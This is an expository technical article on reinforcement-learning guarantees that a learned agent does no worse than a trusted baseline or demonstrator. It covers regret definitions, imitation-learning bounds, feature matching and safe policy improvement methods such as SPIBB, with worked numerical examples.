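# No worse than the demonstrator: safety guarantees for learned agents relative to a baseline policy

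## What "no worse than the demonstrator" means

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act to earn a numerical reward. A baseline guarantee is a theorem that such an agent will do at least as well as some policy that people already trust, such as the habits of a human expert or the control software now in use. *ARMOR* (Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2022) gives as examples an engineered rule for autonomous driving and a heuristic system for medical diagnosis. Such systems are already in use, people know roughly how well they work, and few would accept a replacement that did worse at first on the promise that it would do better later.

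A "no worse" guarantee has to specify what quantity is compared, how large a shortfall is allowed, how likely the guarantee may be to fail, and which run of the baseline the agent has to match. In some environments, the choice of run determines whether the guarantee is meaningful.

### States, policies and returns

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. For a self-driving car, the state might be its position, its speed and the traffic around it, and an action might be a movement of the wheel or pedals. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

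The return of a policy is the total reward it earns on average. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, write it as

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and E averages over the chance in both the policy and the environment. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. When a task lasts a fixed number of steps T, many authors drop the discount and simply add up the rewards.

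A second quantity describes where a policy goes, whatever the reward. The occupancy measure, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) defines it, is the normalized, discounted frequency with which a policy visits each pair of state and action:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes these numbers sum to one. The return equals the sum of d(s, a) · r(s, a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same return under every reward on states and actions, which is why the measure is useful when the reward is unknown.

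The trusted policy, or baseline, appears in three roles. It is a demonstrator when the agent learns from its recorded behaviour, and a mentor when the agent can consult it during the run. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the mentor answers a query by showing the action it would take in the agent's current state. In preference training, the baseline is the reference policy. Developers learn a reward from people's comparisons and train a model to score well on it, usually with a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, which is the one they started with. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes this kind of training as central to the alignment of large generative models.

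### Four forms of the guarantee

The plainest form compares expected returns:

J(agent) ≥ J(baseline)

An agent is no worse than the demonstrator if its average return is at least the baseline's, so that the baseline regret, meaning the baseline's return minus the agent's, is zero or less. Xie and colleagues prove that their algorithm, which learns from recorded data, achieves this with high probability. This definition rules out any shortfall in the average, but the agent may still do much worse than the baseline in some states if it makes up the difference in others, and an average can also hide harm to individuals. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) defines improvement more strictly, as a value at least as high as the baseline's from every starting state. A copy of the baseline meets both definitions, so neither guarantees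 that the agent will do better than the baseline.

Data are finite, and an unlucky sample can mislead any method. Nadjahi and colleagues therefore work with a second form, which researchers call safe policy improvement:

Pr[ J(agent) ≥ J(baseline) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ζ is the tolerated loss and δ the tolerated chance of failure. When ζ is above zero, the name slightly overstates the guarantee, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that improvement does not necessarily follow. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) more candidly calls ζ an admissible performance loss. δ limits the chance of drawing a dataset that produces a bad policy, not the chance of failure each time the policy is used. If δ is 0.05 and many teams each collect their own data and run the procedure, up to one in twenty could get a policy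 that is worse than the baseline by more than ζ, possibly much more. Those teams would get worse results on average for as long as they used it. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) measures this kind of failure directly. Its method adopts a new policy only where it can certify a gain over the baseline from the data, and it kept the error rate at or below 0.05 in more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data.

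Both of these forms judge a finished policy. An agent that learns while it acts needs a guarantee about the learning period too. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to experiment with its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Their condition is

(agent's total reward up to t) ≥ (1 − α) · (baseline's total reward up to t), for every t

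with α = 0.1 in the example. This form permits saving up. If the baseline earns 1 per step and the agent copies it for 1,000 steps, the agent can then spend 111 steps earning nothing at all before its total drops below 90% of the baseline's. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) rules that out with a harsher variant, in which the expected reward must reach the fraction 1 − α in every single round.

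The cumulative form is too strict when applied to the rewards the agent actually receives. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out that even the optimal policy can violate it through bad luck. Allowing for luck would require extra slack that grows like the square root of t. They instead compare the expected rewards of the policies the agent chose with those of the baseline, and require the inequality to hold with high probability.

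The fourth form concerns the total shortfall against a mentor over T steps:

Regret(T) = E[ mentor's total reward − agent's total reward ], with Regret(T)/T → 0 as T grows

Regret is sublinear if its average per step approaches zero as the number of steps grows. Total regret can still grow without limit. If it equals √T after T steps, it reaches 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, while the average per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Plaut and colleagues prove sublinear regret for an agent that asks for help.

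Sublinear regret and the budget condition are separate requirements, and neither implies the other. Suppose the baseline earns 1 per step. An agent that earns 0.9 per step forever always satisfies the budget with α = 0.1, yet its regret after T steps is 0.1T, which grows linearly. An agent that earns nothing for its first √T steps and matches the baseline afterwards has sublinear regret, but it breaks the budget on the first step. Which failure is worse depends on whether the user is more worried about a small permanent loss or poor performance at the start.

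### Heaven or Hell

It isn't clear what the baseline "would have earned", although all of this assumes that it is. Plaut and colleagues show the problem with a very small example. An agent starts in a state with two actions. Action 1 leads to Heaven, where reward is high forever, and Action 2 leads to Hell, where reward is low forever. Nothing in the starting state reveals which action leads where.

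Let the rewards be 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and let the first step give the same reward either way. The mentor takes action 1 and the agent takes action 2. One way to score the agent is to run the mentor separately from the same start and compare their total rewards. From the second step on, the mentor gets 1 per step and the agent gets 0, so regret is T − 1, which is nearly the largest possible.

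The other way is to keep the agent's own sequence of states and ask what reward the mentor would have earned by acting in each of them. Every action in Hell gives a reward of 0, so the mentor would have earned 0 there too, and the agent incurs no regret after the first step.

Plaut and colleagues connect the two scores by adding and subtracting a single term, the reward for the mentor's actions in the agent's states:

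separate-run regret = (mentor in its own states − mentor in the agent's states) + (mentor in the agent's states − agent in the agent's states)

The first bracket measures how much worse the agent's states are, and the second measures how much worse its actions are given those states. In Heaven or Hell, the whole loss of T − 1 comes from the first bracket. An own-state comparison measures only the second, so a car that crashes and then does exactly what an expert would do after the crash would score perfectly.

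Asymptotic optimality, a standard notion of optimality, has the same weakness. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current situation. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that "an agent in a trap is (finally) acting optimally". The choice to enter the trap counts against the agent when it is made, but the definition concerns only the limit, where that choice no longer counts.

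Theorists of online learning, who study repeated decisions against a changing opponent, met the problem separately. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) construct an opponent that remembers only the player's first move. If that move was a particular action, the player loses 1 in every later round whatever it does; otherwise it loses nothing. Standard regret is zero because changing any later move would not have helped. Policy regret, their term for regret measured by replaying the whole game with the alternative policy from the start, grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They add that an algorithm can achieve low standard regret by provoking the opponent into punishing every option equally, so that the alternatives it is compared with also do badly. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) likewise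 calls standard regret inadequate against opponents who adapt.

This also happens outside games with a spiteful opponent. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Learning Live?*, consider a coding agent whose edits stay in a shared workspace, so each new choice of prompt or model inherits the code that earlier choices produced. They prove that a system with just two configurations can have zero regret on the states it actually reached but a policy regret of T − 1.

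People use the own-state comparison partly because it is harmless when every mistake is recoverable, and partly because it is much easier to compute. The agent has seen its own states, but the baseline's separate run never took place, and the losses a system records in ordinary use don't necessarily show what another policy would have lost on its own history. But where mistakes can be permanent, the separate run matches what people mean by "no worse". The first two forms of the guarantee already use the separate run, since they compare returns from the same starting point. Garcelon and colleagues use it in the budget form as well, but they also assume that the environment is ergodic, roughly that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which rules out Hell. For the regret form, a reader has to check which comparison the theorem uses.

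### Why not compare with the best possible policy?

Most of the literature measures regret against the optimal policy or, as Wu and colleagues do, against the single best action in hindsight. This is sensible because the aim is to maximize reward, the optimum is the natural upper limit, and the theorist doesn't have to pick a baseline. When errors are recoverable, algorithms achieve sublinear regret by this measure.

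A guarantee of asymptotic optimality must hold in every environment the agent might be facing, and in some of them the best action is one it has not yet tried, so the agent must eventually try it. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about the consequences for agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. They assume that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or passes permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it could no longer destroy itself. The result concerns an infinite future and an agent that rules out no computable environment in advance, so prior knowledge could weaken it. But it suggests that the standard itself leads to reckless exploration, which a cleverer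 algorithm would not remove.

Matching a baseline is a weaker requirement than matching the optimal policy. The optimal policy earns at least as much as any baseline, so regret against the baseline is never larger than regret against the optimum, and an agent can match the baseline without learning what every untried action does. If the baseline avoids disasters, the agent has a way to avoid them too. But this standard is only as safe as the baseline, so an agent that matches a careless driver will also drive carelessly.

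Even with a lower standard, an agent that knows nothing about the two actions in Heaven or Hell still has to guess, and whichever action it is more likely to choose could be the one that leads to Hell. In that case its expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2, the same bound that Kim and colleagues prove for every selection method that must make its first choice blind. The baseline therefore has to give the agent information, through recordings or answers to its questions, as well as set the standard.

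### Realizability, coverage and pessimism

Realizability, a term that recurs in the proofs, is the assumption that one of the models the learner considers is true. Xie and colleagues apply this assumption to models of the environment, while Plaut and colleagues apply it to models of the mentor's policy, which need not be a good one.

Coverage is how well the recorded data include the states and actions that another policy would reach. Jiang and Xie express one version as an upper limit on the ratio of the probability that the new policy takes an action to the probability that the data-collecting policy took it. If the new policy uses an action that the data-collecting policy never takes, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

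Pessimism means judging a policy by its worst case across the models that are plausible given the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts it with the optimism common in exploring agents, which inflate their estimates for unfamiliar actions to encourage trying them. A pessimistic method lowers those estimates and stays with what the data support.

A method that is pessimistic about the return can still do worse than the baseline. Suppose the data leave two models plausible. The baseline earns 10 under the first and 2 under the second, while a new policy earns 4 under both. A method that maximizes the worst-case return will choose the new policy, because its worst case is 4 and the baseline's is 2. If the first model is true, the new policy earns 6 less than the baseline. Xie and colleagues instead maximize the worst-case difference between a policy's return and the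 baseline's. This difference is −6 for the new policy and 0 for the baseline compared with itself, so their method keeps the baseline. They conclude that the choice of baseline defines the learner's objective and is therefore more than a setting to tune.

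## Matching a demonstrator without knowing the reward

People who drive well usually cannot write down a reward for driving well. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list some of the things a driver trades off, such as speed, following distance and distance from pedestrians, and admit they could not confidently say how to weight them. Imitation learning avoids this problem by training on recordings of a demonstrator's behaviour that contain no rewards. If the agent behaves enough like the demonstrator, it earns nearly the same return under the true reward, even though nobody has specified it.

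### One bound for all rewards

Because the return is a sum of rewards weighted by occupancy, subtracting the agent's return from the demonstrator's gives

J(demonstrator) − J(agent) = Σ [d_D(s, a) − d_A(s, a)] · r(s, a) / (1 − γ)

where d_D and d_A are the occupancy measures of the demonstrator and the agent. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, no term in the sum can be larger than the absolute difference between the two occupancies, so

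J(demonstrator) − J(agent) ≤ Σ |d_D(s, a) − d_A(s, a)| / (1 − γ)

The right-hand side does not depend on the reward. If γ is 0.99 and the absolute differences add up to 0.02, the agent falls short of the demonstrator by at most 2, on a scale where returns run from −100 to 100, whatever the true reward is. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give the same inequality for rewards built from a list of features, and the version here treats each state-action pair as a separate feature.

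The bound is tight, because the shortfall equals it when the reward is +1 on every pair that the demonstrator visits more often than the agent does and −1 on every pair it visits less often. An agent that must be no worse under every bounded reward therefore has to reproduce the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The inequality also holds with the two policies swapped, so such an agent cannot do noticeably better than the demonstrator either.

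### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

The simplest way to imitate is behaviour cloning, which treats the recordings as a prediction problem. The state is the input, the demonstrator's action is the correct answer, and the designer trains a model to predict one from the other. The trouble is that training measures the model's accuracy in states the demonstrator visited, whereas the return depends on the states the agent visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors compound as a result, and that the bound on regret grows with the square of the horizon H, the number of steps in the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem in terms of costs. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step it becomes

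J(agent) ≥ J(demonstrator) − εH²

Here ε is the probability, averaged over steps, that the agent would choose a different action from the demonstrator in the states the demonstrator visits. The bound has two factors of H because the agent leaves the demonstrator's path at some point with probability at most εH, and leaving it can lose all H units of reward.

With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the bound εH² is 100, which is the whole attainable reward. An agent that agrees with the demonstrator 99% of the time may get no reward at all. For example, it could always get the first action wrong and end up where no reward is available, even though it would have copied the other 99 actions perfectly. Its average error in the demonstrator's states would be exactly 0.01. Errors spread evenly over the task do less damage. If each step carries a 1% chance of an irrecoverable mistake, the agent gets about 63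 of the 100 on average.

Errors can multiply even when they are recoverable. Ross and colleagues cite Kääriäinen's example of a model that predicts a sequence one element at a time. The model errs 1% of the time when it is given the correct previous element. When it is given its own previous output instead, it makes about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100 elements, according to their formula. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, likewise warns that low error on held-out demonstrations does not guarantee success at the task.

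Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), has the demonstrator correct the agent during training. The designer trains a first policy on the recordings and lets it act. The demonstrator then labels each state the policy reached with the action they would have taken there, and the designer adds these labels to the data and retrains. Repeating this process over many rounds lets the agent learn from the states that its own mistakes produce. Apart from a constant term, the bound on the shortfall becomes uεH, where ε now measures error in the states visited during training and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the shortfall if the demonstrator acts from then on.

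If u is 1, the bound on the shortfall in the example drops from 100 to 1, but u is that small only when the demonstrator could quickly repair the learner's mistakes. After a permanent mistake, u can be as large as H, which brings the bound back to 100. The method also needs the demonstrator to be willing to say what they would do in situations they would never have got into.

### When the horizon stops mattering

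The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra asked instead how large the loss would be after training on n recorded runs, and found that cloning with the right loss function can avoid any explicit dependence on the horizon. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate the result. The loss is the logarithmic one: the model pays −log π(a | s) for each recorded action, and training minimizes the total. Minimizing it is the same as choosing the policy that makes the recorded runs most probable as wholes, since the environment's own probabilities don't depend on the policy. The fit therefore controls the difference between entire runs, with no need to add up errors step by step. For a deterministic demonstrator it gives, up to a constant factor and with probability at least 1 − δ,

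J(demonstrator) − J(agent) ≤ R · log(|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the most reward a single run can earn and |Π| is the number of policies the learner considers. With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 recorded runs, the right-hand side is about 1.7% of R, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000. If the demonstrator chooses at random among several actions, the leading term is the square root of that fraction, about 13%.

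H can still enter through R and |Π|. A task that gives one reward, for a correct final answer, has R = 1, but one that gives a reward of up to 1 at each step has R = H, and the loss then grows in proportion to the horizon. The number of candidate policies, |Π|, stays fixed as H grows only if the learner uses one rule for all steps. If it learns a separate table of actions for each step, the quadratic rate returns, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites a proof that H²/n is the best possible rate in that setting. The theorem also assumes realizability, which here means that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates.

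So learning from recordings does not necessarily lead to compounding error. Cloning is a sound way to get the guarantee when actions are discrete, there are enough recorded runs, and the model can represent the demonstrator's policy.

### Matching features instead of actions

Abbeel and Ng's method needs less from the demonstrations but more knowledge of the reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane:

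r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

The weights w are unknown, but their absolute values add up to at most 1. Let μ(π) be the list of average discounted feature totals under policy π, so that the policy's return is w · μ(π). If the agent's list is within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, their returns differ by at most ε for every permitted choice of weights. This is the occupancy bound again, with k totals to match instead of one number for every state and action.

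The algorithm looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats. When no weights give the demonstrator a margin above ε, some mixture of the collected policies matches the demonstrator's totals to within ε. The weights the algorithm finds need not be the true ones. Each round requires solving for an optimal policy, so the designer needs a model of the environment or a simulator.

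The number of demonstrations that is enough depends on the number of features, not the number of states. For five features, Abbeel and Ng's formula gives about 5,300 demonstrations to keep the shortfall within 10% of the maximum return with 95% probability. If the features don't quite capture the reward, the extra loss is proportional to the largest error in the reward at any state. This loss is small when the feature list is slightly wrong but can be large when the list omits something important. For example, a driving agent that matches the demonstrator's speed and lane position may still pass closer to cyclists than the demonstrator did if distance from cyclists isn't one of the features.

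### Exceeding the demonstrator when the signs are known

Matching has a drawback that Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), put bluntly: the apprentice does almost as well as the expert, but also almost as badly. They recast the problem as a game. The agent picks a policy, an adversary picks the weights, and the agent tries to maximize its margin over the demonstrator:

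v* = max over policies, min over weights, of [ w · μ(agent) − w · μ(demonstrator) ]

The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. The adversary does best by putting all the weight on the feature the agent has improved least, so the agent in effect maximizes its smallest improvement.

The value v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value is the same whichever player moves first, so we can assume the adversary chooses first. The agent then faces a fixed reward, and an optimal policy for that reward earns at least as much as the demonstrator. With enough demonstrations and rounds of computation, the learned policy earns at least J(demonstrator) + v* − ε with high probability. If some policy is better than the demonstrator on every feature, v* is positive and this bound guarantees improvement, up to the error ε. Xie and colleagues' rule of maximizing the worst-case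 difference from a baseline has the same form, but in their setting the environment is uncertain rather than the reward.

Syed and Schapire tested the method on a simulated three-lane highway, with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove as fast as possible and ignored collisions, hitting other cars 1.1 times per second. Feature matching produced the same collision rate, while the game-playing agent drove just as fast but had 0.5 collisions per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to crash, with 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second. Feature matching reproduced both rates, but the game-playing agent drove at medium speed and had no collisions or departures.

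The improvement comes entirely from the non-negative weights. They encode the designer's knowledge that speed is good and collisions are bad, which the demonstrations did not supply and, in the second case, contradicted. If the designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. Any gain on one is then an equal loss on the other, so v* falls to zero and the agent goes back to imitating the demonstrator. The signs must also be correct over the whole range of feature values the agent can reach. If speed is good only up to a point, a positive weight on speed is wrong beyond that point, and an agent that goes faster than its demonstrator may do worse as a result.

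### Beating each demonstration

Matching the demonstrator's average return is a low bar if some recorded runs are much better than others. In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) aim to beat each run individually. They describe each run by a list of costs and seek behaviour that is at least as good on every cost, a relation known as Pareto dominance. Such behaviour is no worse under any non-negative weighting of the costs, even if each demonstrator weighs them differently.

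Often no single behaviour dominates every run, so the method minimizes how far the agent is from doing so. For one cost, the subdominance is

max(0, α · (agent's cost − demonstration's cost) + β)

where β is a safety margin and α sets how much the cost matters. Let both be 1 and let the demonstration cost 5. An agent with a cost of 3 has a subdominance of 0, one with a cost of 4.5 has 0.5, and one with a cost of 7 has 3. Poor demonstrations are easy to beat by the full margin, so they contribute nothing and don't drag the agent down. The runs that are not beaten by more than the margin determine the result, and their number also limits how often the agent will fail on new people. If 40 of 200 training runs are of this kind, the agent should dominate at least 80% of new demonstrations on average.

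Ziebart and colleagues tried this on recordings of 20 people moving a cursor to a target, with costs for position, speed and acceleration. Their agent dominated 78% of the held-out demonstrations. A standard method that fits a reward to the average demonstration dominated 50%, or 72% after the researchers removed the slowest runs from its training data. In the other 22% of cases, the human was better than their agent on at least one cost, so some set of weights would favour the human. The method needs known costs, non-negative weights and a model or simulator of the environment. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) uses the same measure to pursue the more modest aim of behaviour that the demonstrator would find acceptable, but it still has to assume a class of cost functions.

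### Where the guarantee fails

A human driver can read a police officer's hand signals at a junction, but a car's sensors may miss them. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives such gestures as an example of information that only the demonstrator has. Suppose the officer waves the car on half the time and holds it back the other half, and the demonstrator always obeys. In the recordings, the demonstrator drives on in half of the situations that look identical to the agent and stops in the rest. The best clone picks at random, so it drives on against the signal on a quarter of its arrivals.

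More data won't help, because the clone already matches the demonstrator in everything it can observe. *RAIL* (2026) points out that an agent must behave the same way in states it cannot tell apart, which leaves a minimum error that training cannot remove. The occupancy bound doesn't cover this case because it applies only to rewards that depend on states the agent can measure, and here the reward depends on the signal. An agent that always stopped would be safer, even though it would copy the demonstrator less closely. Sometimes the agent can infer the signal from what it saw earlier, such as the cars ahead being waved through. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) includes an extra term in its bound for information that only the demonstrator can see, and the term vanishes if the agent's history contains all of that information.

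The agent may also be unable to do what the demonstrator does, because its body is different or its model is too small. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues analyse a method that compares whole occupancy measures and assumes a known environment. Even with unlimited data, its guarantee allows the agent to fall short of the demonstrator by up to 3/(1 − γ) times the occupancy distance between the demonstrator and the closest policy the agent can express.

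Cloning can do much worse than that. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, construct cases in which the squared distance between the clone's runs and the demonstrator's is of order H times the best achievable. If the best available policy has a squared distance of 0.001, the clone's could be about 0.1 with 100 steps and as large as the measure allows with 1,000. They prove that no objective that adds up losses step by step can avoid a factor of this order, including the one used to pretrain language models. Another estimator avoids it in principle but is impractical to compute. The clone's error can therefore grow with the horizon again as soon as realizability fails, and realizability is hard to believe for a small model trained on a large one or on human text.

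Continuous actions, such as steering angles, cause a different problem because a learner almost never reproduces them exactly. By the standard of exact agreement, it departs from the demonstrator at once. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that small differences can matter because a few large enough errors can make the system unstable, however accurate the agent is on the demonstrator's path afterwards.

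With few demonstrations, the agent may never have seen the state it is in. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) uses a family of tasks with many separate starting states, each with its own correct first action that nothing else in the environment reveals. If there are 1,000 equally likely starting states and 1,000 demonstrations, about 37% of the states will be missing from the data. The agent can only guess in those states, so with two possible actions it will be wrong on about 18% of its runs. Some Bayesian imitators hand control back in such states instead of guessing.

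### What a copy inherits

When plain imitation works, it reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes along with their skill. People may still want a copy because it can be cheaper, faster or available at night, but its return is no higher than the demonstrator's. Sriraman and colleagues study whether a learner can keep the skill and filter out occasional slips. Their demonstrator follows a good policy but, with probability η at each step, takes an action from a noise distribution instead. Cloning the recordings still gives an agent about as good as the noisy demonstrator. Matching the good policy itself is much harder, even if the learner knows η and the noise distribution.

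The number of recordings it needs from a noisy demonstrator grows roughly like (1 − η)^(−H), because long runs without a slip are rare. With a 5% chance of a slip per step, this factor is about 170 for 100 steps and 28,000 for 200. If the learner can act for itself and ask the noisy demonstrator what they would do in each state it reaches, the number grows only with the square of the horizon. Sriraman and colleagues tested such a method on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with a fifth of the demonstrator's actions corrupted, and on school mathematics problems, with a language model as the noisy teacher. The method clearly beat cloning on both tasks when the noise was high and roughly matched cloning when the noise was low.

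## Improving on a baseline from recorded data

A hospital's records may show what its doctors did and how their patients fared, but the hospital cannot let a learning agent experiment on patients. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from such records alone. Unlike an imitator, the agent can use the recorded rewards as evidence that some actions work better than the ones the baseline usually takes.

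Recorded data provides the least evidence about actions the baseline seldom takes, and a better policy may need to take those actions more often. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) tested the obvious approach of estimating a model of the environment from the data and computing the best policy for that model. On a grid of 25 squares, this approach beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic policy. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even large datasets contained only one or two examples, and a single lucky outcome could make a poor action look excellent.

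### The worst-case gap to the baseline

One protection against lucky samples is to consider every environment that fits the data. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, estimate the probability of each next state from the counts. They treat an environment as plausible if its probabilities stay within a set margin of the estimates at every state-action pair. The margin shrinks like one over the square root of the number of visits to the pair. They then look for the policy that solves

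max over policies, min over plausible environments, of [ J(policy) − J(baseline) ]

The baseline scores zero in every environment, so the highest score is at least zero. If the true environment is among the plausible ones, the highest-scoring policy is no worse than the baseline. Robust baseline regret is the same gap with its sign reversed.

The criterion compares the two policies' returns in the same environment, which makes it much less conservative than comparing the new policy's worst return with the baseline's best. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline in the first state. Both policies then take the same action, which is worth either −10 or +10, and the data do not show which. The new policy's return is therefore −9 or 11, and the baseline's is −10 or 10. Comparing worst with best sets −9 against 10 and rejects the new policy,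 although it earns 1 more in either case. The same test would find the baseline unsafe compared with itself, because its worst return is −10 and its best is 10.

The best policy under this criterion may have to choose actions at random. Suppose the data leave two environments plausible. Action A gains 1 over the baseline in the first environment and nothing in the second, while action B does the reverse. An agent that always takes the same action cannot guarantee any gain, because it may be in the environment where that action gains nothing. An agent that chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin gains 1/2 on average in either environment. Petrik and colleagues use a case with these numbers to prove that a random policy can guarantee an improvement where no deterministic policy can. When the environment is known, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so randomizing helps here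 only because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

Petrik and colleagues also prove that computing the criterion is NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would solve a large family of problems for which no efficient algorithm is known. Even finding the environment where one fixed policy does worst relative to the baseline is NP-hard. To minimize only that policy's return, an adversary could choose the worst transition probabilities at each state-action pair separately, working backwards from later states. To minimize the difference between the policy's return and the baseline's, the adversary needs a single environment that keeps the first low and the second high. Where both policies use the same state-action pair, one choice of probabilities has to serve both purposes. The proof uses this conflict to encode a logical formula as a pair of policies in an uncertain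 environment. The adversary's choices represent setting the variables to true or false, and the difference reaches its lowest value only if those choices make the formula true.

The difficulty disappears if the designer knows exactly how the environment responds to the baseline's actions. The baseline's return is then a fixed number, and the designer only has to compute the new policy's worst return. Petrik and colleagues' practical algorithm treats the estimated responses to the baseline's actions as exact, because the baseline usually collected the data and its own actions are therefore well documented. In their simulations, the algorithm improved on the baseline even with few samples, while trusting the whole estimated model could do much worse. Laroche and colleagues object that many baselines take every action with some small probability. For such a baseline, the algorithm has to treat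 every estimate as exact, so it trusts the whole estimated model after all and can produce catastrophic policies.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues limit where the agent may differ from the baseline, rather than seeking the exact optimum. Their method, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. If a pair occurs fewer than N times, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the baseline does. In each state, all the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that occur at least N times. The method then recomputes the values under the new policy and repeats until the policy stops changing.

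In the worked example for SPIBB, a state has four actions with estimated values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the baseline takes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The first and fourth actions have too little data for reliable estimates. An agent that trusted all its estimates would always take the fourth action. SPIBB keeps the first at 0.1 and the fourth at 0.2, and moves the second action's 0.4 to the third, which rises to 0.7. The average estimated value rises from 2.6 to 3.0, and the gain doesn't depend on the estimates for the first and fourth actions.

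Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(new) ≥ J(baseline) + predicted gain − [4V/(1 − γ)] · √[ (2/N) · log(2 · |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ) ]

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and V is the largest possible magnitude of a return. The predicted gain is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the estimated model. It is never negative, because the method can choose the baseline itself. The square root bounds the error in the estimated transition probabilities at any state-action pair with at least N visits. The term 2^|S| is the number of possible sets of next states, and the estimate must be accurate for all of them. The factor in front of the square root converts the error in probabilities into an error in returns, once for each of the two policies.

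The theorem sets no minimum count for the rare pairs because both policies treat them alike. The proof merges each well-tested action with any rarely tested actions that follow it, up to the next well-tested one, into one longer move. The data show how these longer moves turn out because the baseline produced them, so this step requires the baseline to have collected the data. When Laroche and colleagues used data from a uniformly random policy instead, SPIBB still beat its competitors, but it was not completely safe when N was 10 or less and there were 20 or fewer recorded runs.

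They also tried a variant that can lower the probability of a poorly tested action but not raise it. In the worked example, it drops the first action and gives the third a probability of 0.8. The proof does not cover this variant, but the variant was safer than the original in most of their tests. A likely reason is that a reasonable baseline tends to choose better-than-average actions, so an action it rarely takes and that looks bad in the data probably is bad.

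### How much data the theorem requires

To choose N in advance, a designer can set the predicted gain to zero and solve for the tolerance ζ:

N = [32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)] · log(2 · |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ)

With 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of a tenth of V, the first factor is 1.28 million and the logarithm is 25.6, so N is about 32.8 million. The agent needs that many visits to each state-action pair before it may depart from the baseline there. If a pair came up once every second, this would take just over a year.

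The first factor accounts for most of the samples required. An error in the transition probabilities repeats at every step, and a discount factor of 0.95 gives an effective horizon of about 20 steps. The absolute errors in the estimated probabilities at each state-action pair must therefore sum to at most 0.00125, and that precision takes millions of samples.

Laroche and colleagues ran experiments with N set to 5, 10 or 20, including some on a grid with these same numbers of states and actions and the same discount factor. With N = 20, the theorem's tolerance is about 128V before subtracting the predicted gain. No policy can fall short of another by more than 2V, so the theorem gives no protection until N reaches about 82,000.

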